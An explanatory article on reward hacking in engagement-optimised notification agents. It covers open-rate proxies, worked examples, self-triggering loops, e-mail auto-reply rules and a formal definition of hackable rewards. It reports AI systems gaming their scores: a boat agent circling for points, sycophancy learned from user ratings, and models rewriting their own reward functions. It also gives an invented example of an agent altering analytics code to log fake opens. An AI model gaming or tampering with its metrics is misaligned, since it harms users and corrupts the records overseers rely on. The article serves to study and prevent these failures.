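# Reward hacking in agents that optimise engagement: the infinite-notification loop

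## Agents, rewards and engagement signals

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system raises the score its designers use to judge it, but fails to achieve or harms the goal behind that score. In a hypothetical example, a software agent manages a phone app's notifications, and the company scores it on opens, meaning taps on the notifications it sends. Each additional notification has some chance of being tapped, so the agent sends more and more. Its score rises, but users get annoyed, and some turn off notifications while others delete the app.

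In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report collecting around 60 real cases of agents earning reward without doing what their designers intended. In one, an agent steered a boat in a racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it points for hitting green blocks along the way, but it learned to go round in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. In the notification case, the points come from people, who can tire of the notifications and leave.

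### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses actions in response to what it observes. It can be a small model that a company trained on past data, or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with access to tools. The notification agent observes a user and a candidate message, then chooses between two actions, sending the message or holding it back. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose.

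Real systems look much like this. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the one at Twitter. The software periodically went through all users who had not reached a daily limit and, for each one, gathered posts that might interest them, ranked the posts and selected one. The policy took the user and the selected post as input and output 1 (send) or 0 (do not send). After each send, the software logged the user, the post and whether the user opened the notification.

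That last entry supplies the reward, the number the policy should maximise. An opened notification counts as 1 and an ignored one as 0. An unsent notification also counts as 0, because nobody can open it.

One notification can change how a user treats the next, so O'Brien and colleagues add up rewards over the future:

y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + γ³y₃ + …

Here y₀ is the reward for the current notification, y₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to just under 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an open ten notifications from now adds about 0.35 to the total, and an open fifty from now adds about 0.005. With γ at 0, only the current notification counts. Engineers call this kind of policy myopic, and under it there is never a reason to hold a message back. A firm that cares whether people still use its app in a year may need a γ very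 close to 1, but O'Brien and colleagues note that such a value is hard to measure and to optimise.

Even with a good discount factor, the agent's reward differs from the intended goal, which in the example is that users hear about things they are glad to know. No log records this, so the company measures and optimises opens instead, making opens a proxy metric. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their own formula has this problem, since a user may open a notification and get nothing of value from it.

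### The signals and how they travel

An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as an open or a visit, that a company treats as a sign of interest. Companies use some signals individually and add others up into totals for the whole app.

| Signal | What it captures | How the company gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A user taps a notification | Code inside the app logs the tap and the message's identity |
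| Click | A user taps an item or link | The app or web page reports the tap |
| Session | One visit to the app | The app logs a start event when the user begins to use it |
| Reaction | A like, a comment, a thumbs-up | The app sends it to the company's servers along with the item |
| Daily active users | The number of people who use the app on a given day | Servers count the accounts with activity that day |
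| Retention | Whether people keep coming back | Analysts compare activity across weeks or months |

Some of these measures overlap. At Twitter, a user who opened a notification counted as active for that day, so an agent that increased opens tended to increase daily active users as well. Two further measures matter for notifications. The open rate is the share of sent notifications that users open, and reachability is the number of users who still allow the app to send them notifications.

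What an optimising system can learn about a notification depends on which events are recorded. Firebase's *Understanding message delivery* describes these records for Google's widely available messaging service. The app company sends its message to Firebase, which logs that it accepted the message and passes it on, using Apple's delivery service for iPhones. An Android phone can then report that the message arrived and that it appeared on the screen. If the user taps it, the app logs an open. Phones send these records in batches, so the figures can lag by up to 24 hours. The company can export its records to a database, where engineers can compare what it sent with what users did. Firebase mentions custom machine-learning models as one use for the exported data.

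A company that relies on default analytics has a fairly complete record of taps on notifications, each linked to a message, but a patchy record of signs that people are annoyed or have given up. According to Google's *Automatically collected events*, the standard analytics code logs a notification open on both Android phones and iPhones, but it logs a dismissed notification or a deleted app on Android only. OneSignal, another push service, warns its customers that an unsubscribe in a message's report reflects an earlier decision, so they cannot attribute it to that message's timing or content. It also counts "influenced opens", which are visits to the app that follow a notification without a tap on it, within a time window that the customer sets. Some of those visits would presumably have happened anyway.

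Even a complete record would need interpretation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by academic and industry experts on recommender systems, places signals on several scales, including impulsive to deliberative and ambiguous to clear. A click takes little effort and can reflect interest, irritation or an accidental tap, while a survey answer takes more thought and is easier to interpret. Google's analytics code logs "user engagement" once an app has been in the foreground for just one second.

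### What Facebook's system predicts

Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, shows how a large firm uses these signals. An event on the platform, such as a post by someone the user follows, generates a candidate notification. The system removes candidates that the user's settings rule out and applies integrity checks. Some notifications, such as those about comments on the user's own posts, go straight to the notification tab. The system scores the others, makes predictions about them and decides whether to send each one inside Facebook. It then scores and predicts again to decide whether to push the notification to the user's phone.

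Facebook's system predicts how likely a user is to want a push notification, click it, open the Facebook app after receiving it, react to the content behind it, and turn push notifications off because of it. The last prediction estimates the damage a notification might do, an estimate the invented agent lacks. Meta does not say how much weight each prediction carries, and those weights determine whether a likely click outweighs a possible opt-out.

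Meta also lists examples of the signals it uses for each prediction. To predict whether a person wants a notification, it uses signals such as how many notifications of that type they have clicked, how long ago they were last active, and what kind of device they use. It also uses past clicks and the time since the last activity to predict whether the person will click. Judging by these examples, the estimate of what people want depends heavily on what they have clicked. That may be a reasonable guess, but it makes the system unlikely to detect users who keep clicking notifications they would rather not get.

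### Why firms rely on engagement

Engagement data are easy to collect because users produce them by using the app. Survey answers are closer to the intended goal but far scarcer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms. According to the paper, platforms show survey questions about individual items to only a small fraction of users, and many train models to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform put the correlation between these predictions and actual answers at around 0.2, which is weak.

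Engagement signals also give quick results, since a change in clicks shows up within the week or two that a typical product test lasts, while a change in loyalty may take months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that more time on an ad-funded platform means more advertising revenue, and that firms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

The more respectable reason for optimising engagement is that it carries information about what people value. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect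 of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used measures of quality. People may also come back without being satisfied. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

The choice of signal also matters. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. By its own account, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

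All this evidence concerns correlations, and a correlation may break down once a system strongly optimises one of the variables. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

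### Three ways a metric steers an agent

A metric can influence an agent's behaviour through its training, through the tests that decide which version a company keeps, or through the instructions in its prompt. A company that wants to reduce this influence has to know which of these is responsible, because retraining the model will not help if the problem is in the tests or the prompt.

Training is the most direct way for engagement signals to shape an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them by a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. The new version flattered people and endorsed their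 doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed, alongside other changes. Notification systems often use engagement signals slightly differently, with similar results. According to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), Instagram trains its models for click-through rate, the probability of a click, and for other measures such as time spent. Meta acknowledges that such models can make notifications feel spammy over time and lead people to disable them.

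A metric can also influence an agent that never trained on it, if the company uses the metric to choose between versions. Companies usually make this choice with an A/B test, in which they randomly give one group of users the current version and another group the new one, then compare the groups' behaviour over a fixed period. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports that technology companies run hundreds or even thousands of these tests at once, each on millions of users.

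An A/B test is good evidence that a change moved a metric, but it doesn't show whether the metric reflects anything users care about. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) explains that firms usually decide by a measure such as clicks or sessions per user, which they assume goes along with quality. Suppose a company tries twenty wordings for its notifications every fortnight and keeps whichever gets the most opens. After a year, its notifications will look much as if someone had trained a model to get opens, even though no model was ever rewarded for them.

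This kind of selection happens over different timescales. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish launch tests of one or two weeks from six-to-twelve-month comparisons with a holdout, a group of users who do not get the new features, and from company-wide goals. A firm can set yearly goals that protect its users' long-term interests and still decide every launch by clicks. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025. Some of its expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but users seemed to like it in A/B tests, and the company relied on the tests.

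AI agents have begun to judge some A/B tests. In *AgentX* (2026), a system for improving recommender systems, an agent reads the results of a test and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. It also checks guardrail metrics, which are measures that should not get worse while the main one improves. If a change breaches one of these, it goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough.

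A prompt is the newest way to make a metric an agent's goal, and the quickest to change. A company can give a language model the tools to write and send notifications and instruct it to raise this week's open rate. The open rate then becomes the goal because the model follows instructions, with no retraining or contest between versions. OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o shows how quickly a prompt change can take effect, although the company was restraining the model rather than trying to raise a metric. Late on a Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and this removed much of the problem. The full return to the older model began on the Monday and took about 24 hours.

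## How a notification agent ends up sending without limit

O'Brien and colleagues show that a myopic agent scored on opens will send everything it can. Sending a notification earns an expected reward of p, the probability that the user opens it, while holding it back earns zero. Even a message that suits the user poorly has some chance of being opened, so p is above zero and sending always has the higher expected reward. In the paper's notation, the best myopic policy is π(u, x) = 1 for every user u and every message x.

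The argument works however small p is. Someone who has opened nothing for a month may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of tapping the next message, which is better than zero. More accurate predictions don't help, because the agent sends even when it has a precise estimate of how unlikely an open is. Always sending is the correct policy under the rule the company chose, because it earns the highest score.

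The agent keeps sending because it faces the same choice every time it runs and always decides to send. How often it sends depends on its schedule. At Twitter, an always-send policy meant that each user got one notification every time the software went through its users, until they reached the daily limit. A language model that writes its own notifications would not have to wait for a suitable post.

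The conclusion follows less automatically if the company scores visits instead of opens, because people also visit apps unprompted and the agent can score even when it holds a notification back. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that LinkedIn used for notifications that could wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. The software estimated how likely the user was to visit within a set time with the notification and without it. It divided the difference by the probability of a visit without the notification, and sent the notification if the result exceeded a threshold. In made-up figures, raising the chance of a visit from 10% to 12% gives 0.2, while raising it from 80% to 82% gives 0.025, so the rule favours sending notifications to people who rarely visit.

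With the threshold at zero, this system sends whenever a notification makes a visit even slightly more likely. Yuan and colleagues expect this to annoy users and reduce their visits in the long run. An agent scored on visits can decline to send, but a myopic one ignores the long-run loss and declines only when the notification would not make a visit more likely.

### The premises and what removes them

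The argument that a notification agent will always send depends on three premises: the agent receives no penalty for sending, any harm comes later or never affects its score, and there is no cap on the number of sends. Engineers have found ways to make each premise false.

Subtracting points for each notification gives the agent a reason not to send. If it loses c points per notification, its expected reward for sending is p − c, where p is the predicted chance of an open, so it sends only when p is greater than c. Setting a minimum threshold for p has the same effect, and Twitter's existing system used one. Engineers ran A/B tests to set a separate threshold for each of six types of user. O'Brien and colleagues write that this took so much work that people rarely repeated it, so a bad threshold could stay in place long after other parts of the system had changed.

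To account for later harm, the agent needs both a discount factor above zero and a model in which today's notifications affect tomorrow's opens. O'Brien and colleagues built such a model around streaks, meaning the number of notifications in a row that a user has opened or ignored. Users who had ignored several in a row were less likely to open the next one. The notifications might not cause all of this pattern, since a user who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends would also produce it. The engineers therefore added a setting, κ (kappa), for the share they believed the notifications caused. With κ at zero, the agent goes back to sending everything, whatever its discount factor, because nothing in its model connects sending now with fewer opens later.

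A company can also penalise harm directly. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the agent that ByteDance uses for push notifications on Douyin, its Chinese video app. The agent gains reward when a user becomes active and loses an adjustable amount when a user switches notifications off. It can earn the activity reward only once a day per user, so further notifications that day bring no gain once the user has been active, whereas an agent scored on opens can keep earning reward from the same person.

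| Remedy | Premise it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A charge per send, or a minimum chance of an open | Sending is free | The agent sends everything above the line, however many messages that is |
| A discount factor above zero and a model of users' reactions | Harm comes later | The agent ignores harm that does not reduce opens |
| A penalty when users switch notifications off | Harm goes unmeasured | The agent ignores annoyed users who leave them on |
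| A daily limit or a minimum gap | There is no cap | The agent sends up to the limit every day |

If a daily cap is the only remedy, whoever sets it is in effect choosing the agent's policy, because an agent that always sends when allowed will send five notifications a day under a cap of five.

Some evidence supports the premise that harm comes later. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what technology companies have learned about measuring long-run effects, cites a case in which Facebook began sending only relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the comparison group. The paper also reports that when social media companies change how they rank content, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. That figure is for feeds, but if notifications behave similarly, a two-week test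 would catch less than half of the damage.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user opens the k-th notification of the day with probability 0.30 × 0.8^(k−1). That gives 30% for the first notification, 24% for the second, about 12% for the fifth and 0.4% for the twentieth. Each ignored notification carries a 1% chance that the user switches notifications off permanently. The company is choosing whether to send 1, 5 or 20 a day.

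For n notifications, the expected number of opens in a day is

0.30 + 0.24 + 0.192 + … = 1.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

This comes to 0.30 opens a day for one notification, 1.01 for five and 1.48 for twenty. A myopic agent prefers twenty, and it would prefer twenty-one to twenty. Opens can never exceed 1.5 a day, so all the notifications after the twentieth together add less than 0.02, but the agent keeps sending them to get that small gain.

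Over longer periods, the total also depends on how many users still allow notifications. Someone who gets five a day ignores 5 − 1.01 = 3.99 of them on average, so the chance that they leave notifications on that day is 0.99^3.99, or about 0.961. Call this probability s. It is 0.993 for one notification a day and 0.830 for twenty. Expected opens over d days are then

(daily opens) × (1 + s + s² + … + s^(d−1)) = (daily opens) × (1 − s^d) / (1 − s)

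For simplicity, this calculation uses the average number of ignored notifications to work out the daily risk that someone switches notifications off, which changes the results by less than 1%. It also assumes that people who switch them off do so at the end of the day.

| Period | 1 a day | 5 a day | 20 a day | Most opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.48 | 20 a day |
| 7 days | 2.06 | 6.28 | 6.36 | 20 a day |
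| 28 days | 7.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 5 a day |
| 1 year | 39.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 1 a day |

Twenty notifications a day is still narrowly ahead in total opens after a week, but five a day overtakes it on the eighth day. By the end of the first week, 73% of the people getting twenty a day have switched notifications off, compared with 24% of those getting five and 5% of those getting one. A company that ran a seven-day test and looked only at opens would launch a policy that had just lost nearly three-quarters of its audience. After 28 days almost nobody in the twenty-a-day group still has notifications on, so its total stays at 8.7 for the rest of the year. One a day takes the lead after a little more than four months.

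A discount factor has much the same effect as the length of the period. If γ applies once a day, instead of once per notification as in O'Brien and colleagues' formula, sending twenty notifications a day is the best of the three policies for any γ below about 0.81. Five a day is best from there up to about 0.993, a range that includes the seemingly far-sighted value of 0.99, and one a day is best above that.

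To count value to the user as well as opens, suppose that the user gains 1 unit from opening the day's first notification and nothing from opening any other, and loses 0.05 units for each notification received. One a day is worth 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 units to the user, five a day are worth 0.05, and twenty a day are worth −0.70. Going from one notification a day to twenty multiplies daily opens by almost five and leaves the user worse off than with no notifications at all.

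Penalising the agent for the user's annoyance does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the company deducts 0.05 points per send, which exactly matches the annoyance to the user. A myopic agent will send as long as the chance of an open is above 5%, which means nine notifications a day and a value to the user of −0.15. The value is negative because, although the penalty is correct, the company still rewards the agent for opens that are worth nothing to the user.

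In this example, an agent that maximises opens over a whole year picks the policy that is also best for users, but only because annoyed users soon switch notifications off. If each ignored notification carries a 0.01% chance of a switch-off instead of 1%, expected opens over the year are 108 for one notification a day, 343 for five and 394 for twenty. The agent then sends twenty a day, and the average user loses about 186 units of value, whereas they would have gained about 90 from one a day. O'Brien and colleagues describe changes in reachability as rare events, so the lower risk may be closer to reality. Optimising over a longer period protects people to the extent that they leave when they are unhappy. It does little for someone who puts up with the notifications because the same app carries messages from family.

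### When opens set off more notifications

An always-send agent needs something to run it again, such as a schedule. In a self-triggering loop, people's responses trigger the next run. For example, a social app might tell a user's friends whenever the user looks at a shared photo album. When one person opens a notification about the album, the app notifies four friends. Some of them open their notifications, and the app notifies four friends of each. Every step may look reasonable to the app's designers.

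Whether the chain keeps going depends on one number, m, the average number of new notifications that each notification sets off:

m = (probability of an open) × (notifications sent after each open)

With invented numbers again, if people open 30% of notifications and each open sets off four more, m is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the chain can grow for ever. On average, one notification leads to about 6 in the tenth round, 38 in the twentieth and 9,100 in the fiftieth. If each open sets off only three more, m is 0.9, so each round is smaller on average than the last and the chain eventually dies out. The expected total, including the first notification, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

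Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they first studied it in the nineteenth century to find out how often family names die out. Their results show why such a fault could be hard to catch in testing. Even with m at 1.2, most chains stop by themselves, since 70% of first notifications go unopened. The probability x that a chain eventually dies out satisfies

x = 0.7 + 0.3x⁴

The relevant solution is about 0.88, so only 12% of chains grow without end. An engineer who sends five test notifications has a slightly better than even chance of seeing all five chains die out. Once the live app has started twenty chains, there is a 92% chance that at least one will grow without end. The safe version can also look alarming, because chain lengths vary widely around the average of ten. With m at 0.9, roughly one chain in fifty reaches a hundred notifications before it stops.

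An agent scored on opens has no reason to stop a runaway chain, because each round produces more opens than the last. Monitoring the open rate would not reveal the problem either, because in this simple model the rate stays at 30% throughout.

Real people would get tired of the notifications and open fewer of them, and m would eventually drop below 1. But if a program automatically opens every message, the probability of an open stays at 1, and a single follow-up per open keeps the chain going forever. With two follow-ups per open, the number of messages doubles every round.

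People can keep a chain going even when they want it to stop. In October 1997 a Microsoft employee noticed they were on an unfamiliar mailing list of about 13,000 addresses and wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Others replied to everyone, either to make the same request or to ask people to stop replying. One employee estimated that the episode produced 15 million e-mails. Each message reached about 13,000 people, so m was above 1 as long as more than one reader in 13,000 replied to the list. An agent that treated replies as a sign of interest would have counted the complaints as engagement.

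### E-mail auto-replies

E-mail engineers dealt with self-triggering loops long before anyone built notification agents. For example, two people switch on automatic replies for their holidays, and one writes to the other just before leaving. The second person's software sends an out-of-office message, the first person's software answers it, and the two programs can keep replying to each other until someone intervenes. Each program sends exactly one reply to every message, so m is exactly 1 and the chain never ends by chance.

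Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set out standard rules for preventing this. The document also covers a worse fault that programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message causes several more and each of those triggers the same fault. Its main rules are as follows:

- An automatic reply should carry a header field, Auto-Submitted, that marks it as automatic, and other automatic responders should not answer a message marked this way.
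- A holiday responder should not send the same reply to the same person again within several days. The recommended default is seven.
- A responder should send each reply to only one address.
- An automatic reply can carry an empty return address, and responders must not send anything to an empty address.

In the branching model, the header and the empty return address reduce the chance of a further reply to zero if both programs follow the rules. The single-address rule keeps the number of follow-ups at one. The seven-day rule works even when the other program ignores the standard, because it depends only on the responder's own record of what it has sent.

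Limiting the length of the chain is much less effective. *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) describes a user with three accounts who wants every message to reach all of them and sets each account to forward its mail to the other two. Each message then produces two more. Mail software can count how many times servers have passed a message on and give up after a fixed number. This eventually stops the loop, but with a limit of 50 steps, the original sender would first receive 2^50 failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Limiting a notification agent's chains to 50 rounds would have the same weakness, which a limit on messages per person would avoid.

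Bernstein's remedy was to have each forwarding account add its address to the message and refuse any message that already contained that address. If at least two of the three servers follow this rule, the message bounces only a few times. If only one does, the other two still loop, but the total falls to a few hundred. Bernstein did not think anyone could solve the problem for good, since a badly behaved server elsewhere can defeat any method. A company that runs its own notification system is better placed because it controls every step up to the user's phone. It loses some of that advantage when other companies' agents read and answer its messages.

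### Loops in today's agents

Some notification agents now set their own schedule. In the Douyin system that Zhang and colleagues describe, one model decides whether to send a notification and another decides how long to wait before the system runs again for that user. Because the second model might choose waits that were far too short, the engineers added fixed rules that block another run for a period after each notification and after the user has been active in the app. These blocks last minutes rather than hours and only stop extreme cases. The engineers also used a learned estimate of long-term value in the sending model but not in the scheduling model. They had found that it could improve performance, but was harder to tune and prone to reward hacking when the data were noisy.

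Even with these safeguards, some users get more than 30 notifications a day. Zhang and colleagues report that improving how the sending model estimates future reward cut the proportion of such users by a relative 9.3%, but they do not give the proportion itself.

Agents built on language models often run in loops by design. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 such projects for loops that might never end. The search software flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the search covered only faults visible in the code, so there may be others. The study also did not measure how often these programs have looped endlessly in use.

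All 68 cases lacked a reliable limit on the repeated steps. The common tools for building agents offer limits, but developers leave them out or attach them to the wrong part of the program. In an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant, the program calls a language model. If the answer is empty, the program adds a request for a real one and calls the model again, with no maximum number of attempts. The loop ends when the model gives a usable answer, but nothing guarantees that it will, so Hou and colleagues do not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit. Most of the cases they found would mainly waste money on calls to the model. In a notification agent, the repeated step could be sending a message to a customer.

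*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes four deliberate attempts, with mixed results, to create endless loops using language-model agents with access to e-mail, a chat service and files. When a user asked one agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. When the user asked it to watch a file that its own checks would alter, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, an agent mistook its own posts for those of a copy of itself, but it realised its mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

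The fourth attempt produced a lasting loop. The user told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so each reply prompted another, as happens when two holiday auto-responders email each other. The agents followed these instructions for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, so the exchange was slow and cheap to run. The researchers had the idea after an earlier incident in which the agents' owner saw two of them replying to each other, panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep that conversation going.

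## What counts as reward hacking and what only looks like it

The two agents that answered each other for nine days were following a user's instructions, and the researchers mention no score that depended on their messages. A loop like that can waste money or annoy people without being reward hacking. To show that an agent has hacked its reward, an investigator needs evidence that a score shaped the agent's behaviour through training, selection or a prompt. The behaviour must also have raised that score while failing to advance, or harming, the goal the score was meant to measure.

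The boat-racing agent is the classic case because all of this evidence exists for it. OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions* describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

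### Failures that resemble it

Several other failures can fill a phone with notifications, and each needs a different repair. The cases in this table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Notification case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The score rises and the goal behind it suffers | An agent scored on opens sends 20 notifications a day |
| Specification gaming | The agent meets the letter of its instructions and misses their purpose | Told to inform every customer of a price rise by Friday, an agent sends them all the words "Our terms have changed" |
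| Reward tampering | The agent changes the measurement itself | An agent with access to the analytics code makes it log an open whenever a notification appears on screen |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent learns the wrong goal from correct rewards | An agent trained on accurate satisfaction ratings during a World Cup learns to send football scores, and carries on after the tournament |
| Plain software fault | The code misbehaves, whatever the score | A server sends a notification, receives no confirmation and sends it again, all night |
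| A bad goal, honestly stated | The metric matches what the firm wants, and users suffer | A firm that wants only opens gets them from an agent that sends 20 notifications a day |

Researchers disagree about how reward hacking differs from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. That covers reward hacking, and also cases like the price rise, where there is no number to push up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates them by when they happen, using "reward hacking" when a model learns to exploit flaws during training and "specification gaming" when it exploits them in use. By that definition, a language model told to raise this week's open rate could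 not be reward hacking, because nobody trained it on opens. The broader definition includes it, because the agent is pursuing the open rate whether or not it was trained to.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. In practice, tampering is distinctive because it makes the records false. An agent that rewrites the analytics code is credited with opens that never happened, whereas the opens it gets by sending 20 notifications a day are real. Krakovna and colleagues also count a subtler form of tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Their example is a traffic system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach.

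There is some evidence that language models can learn to tamper with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions, without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time in new environments, and the training was artificial. However, neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated the tampering.

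A reward-hacking agent keeps a high score while failing at the intended goal, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the score falls too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers substituted a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. The reward function was correct throughout, so the agent's score fell along with its performance. In the World Cup example, satisfaction ratings would drop after the tournament, and a company that still collected them would notice.

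Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. They class this as a capability failure because the agent no longer pursued any goal competently.

A behaviour is probably a plain software fault if it would continue after the company stopped measuring engagement, as the server in the table would keep resending its message. But an optimiser can also discover a fault and exploit it. If a malformed link logged two opens for every tap, an agent trained on opens would learn to send malformed links, and that would be reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* separates flaws in the reward, which call for a new reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for a bug fix, but says the boundary is fuzzy.

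### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, over a set of policies that the agent might follow. Write J(π) for the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. The two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

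A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A switch that raises the proxy but leaves the true reward unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

In the worked example, opens are the proxy and value to the user is the true reward. Going from 1 notification a day to 20 raises daily opens from 0.30 to 1.48 but lowers value from 0.25 to −0.70, so the pair is hackable. The pair is not hackable if the agent can send only 0 or 1 a day, because going from 0 to 1 raises both opens and value. This result depends on all messages being alike. If the agent can choose between a useful message that 30% of users open and a misleading one that 40% open, it can hack its reward with one notification a day.

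Skalse and colleagues then ask when an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. Their main theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states and actions, and policies that may choose at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of these conditions holds:

- They are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.
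- At least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

The paper's abstract gives only the second exception, but the theorem allows both. Neither helps a company much in choosing a metric, because an equivalent proxy already contains the full ranking that the company could not write down, and a trivial one gives the agent nothing to learn from.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

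The theorem follows from the way rewards add up. A policy's total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over every state s and action a, R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, and F(s, a) is the policy's visit count, the discounted number of times it is expected to do so. The total is therefore linear in the visit counts: each additional visit adds the same amount, however many there have been.

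Because of linearity, we can picture policies as points on a map, with their visit counts as coordinates. Each reward function increases steadily in one direction. Suppose the proxy increases to the north and the true reward to the north-east. A step west-north-west then goes slightly north, which raises the proxy, but much further west, which lowers the true reward. Some step of this kind exists unless the two directions coincide, which makes the reward functions equivalent, or one reward function is flat, which makes it trivial.

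Confining the agent to a small region of the map does not help if the agent can still step in any direction there, because the directions are the same everywhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the agent uses only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

A finite set of policies is different, because the agent can only switch between separate policies and may have no harmful switch available. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any finite set, there is at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so at the first tie, the altered reward gives equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently but has not yet reversed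 the order of any.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the "almost" to correct an oversight in the original theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so a proxy can only rank the two in the same order as the true reward, rank them in the opposite order, or tie them. For example, opens agree with value when the choice is between 0 and 1 notification a day, but reverse it when the choice is between 1 and 20.

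If the agent can send 1, 5 or 20 notifications a day, an unhackable proxy is easy to construct. The company could give the agent a point for each day on which it sends five or fewer. Users prefer 1 to 5 and 5 to 20. The proxy scores 1 and 5 equally but both above 20, so no change that raises the score makes users worse off.

If the agent can also choose the number of notifications at random each morning, the guarantee no longer holds. Ignoring users who turn notifications off, sending 5 notifications every day scores 1 point a day and is worth 0.05 units to the user. Sending 1 on 95% of days and 20 on the rest scores 0.95 and is worth about 0.20. Switching from the random policy to the steady one raises the score and lowers the value, as the theorem requires.

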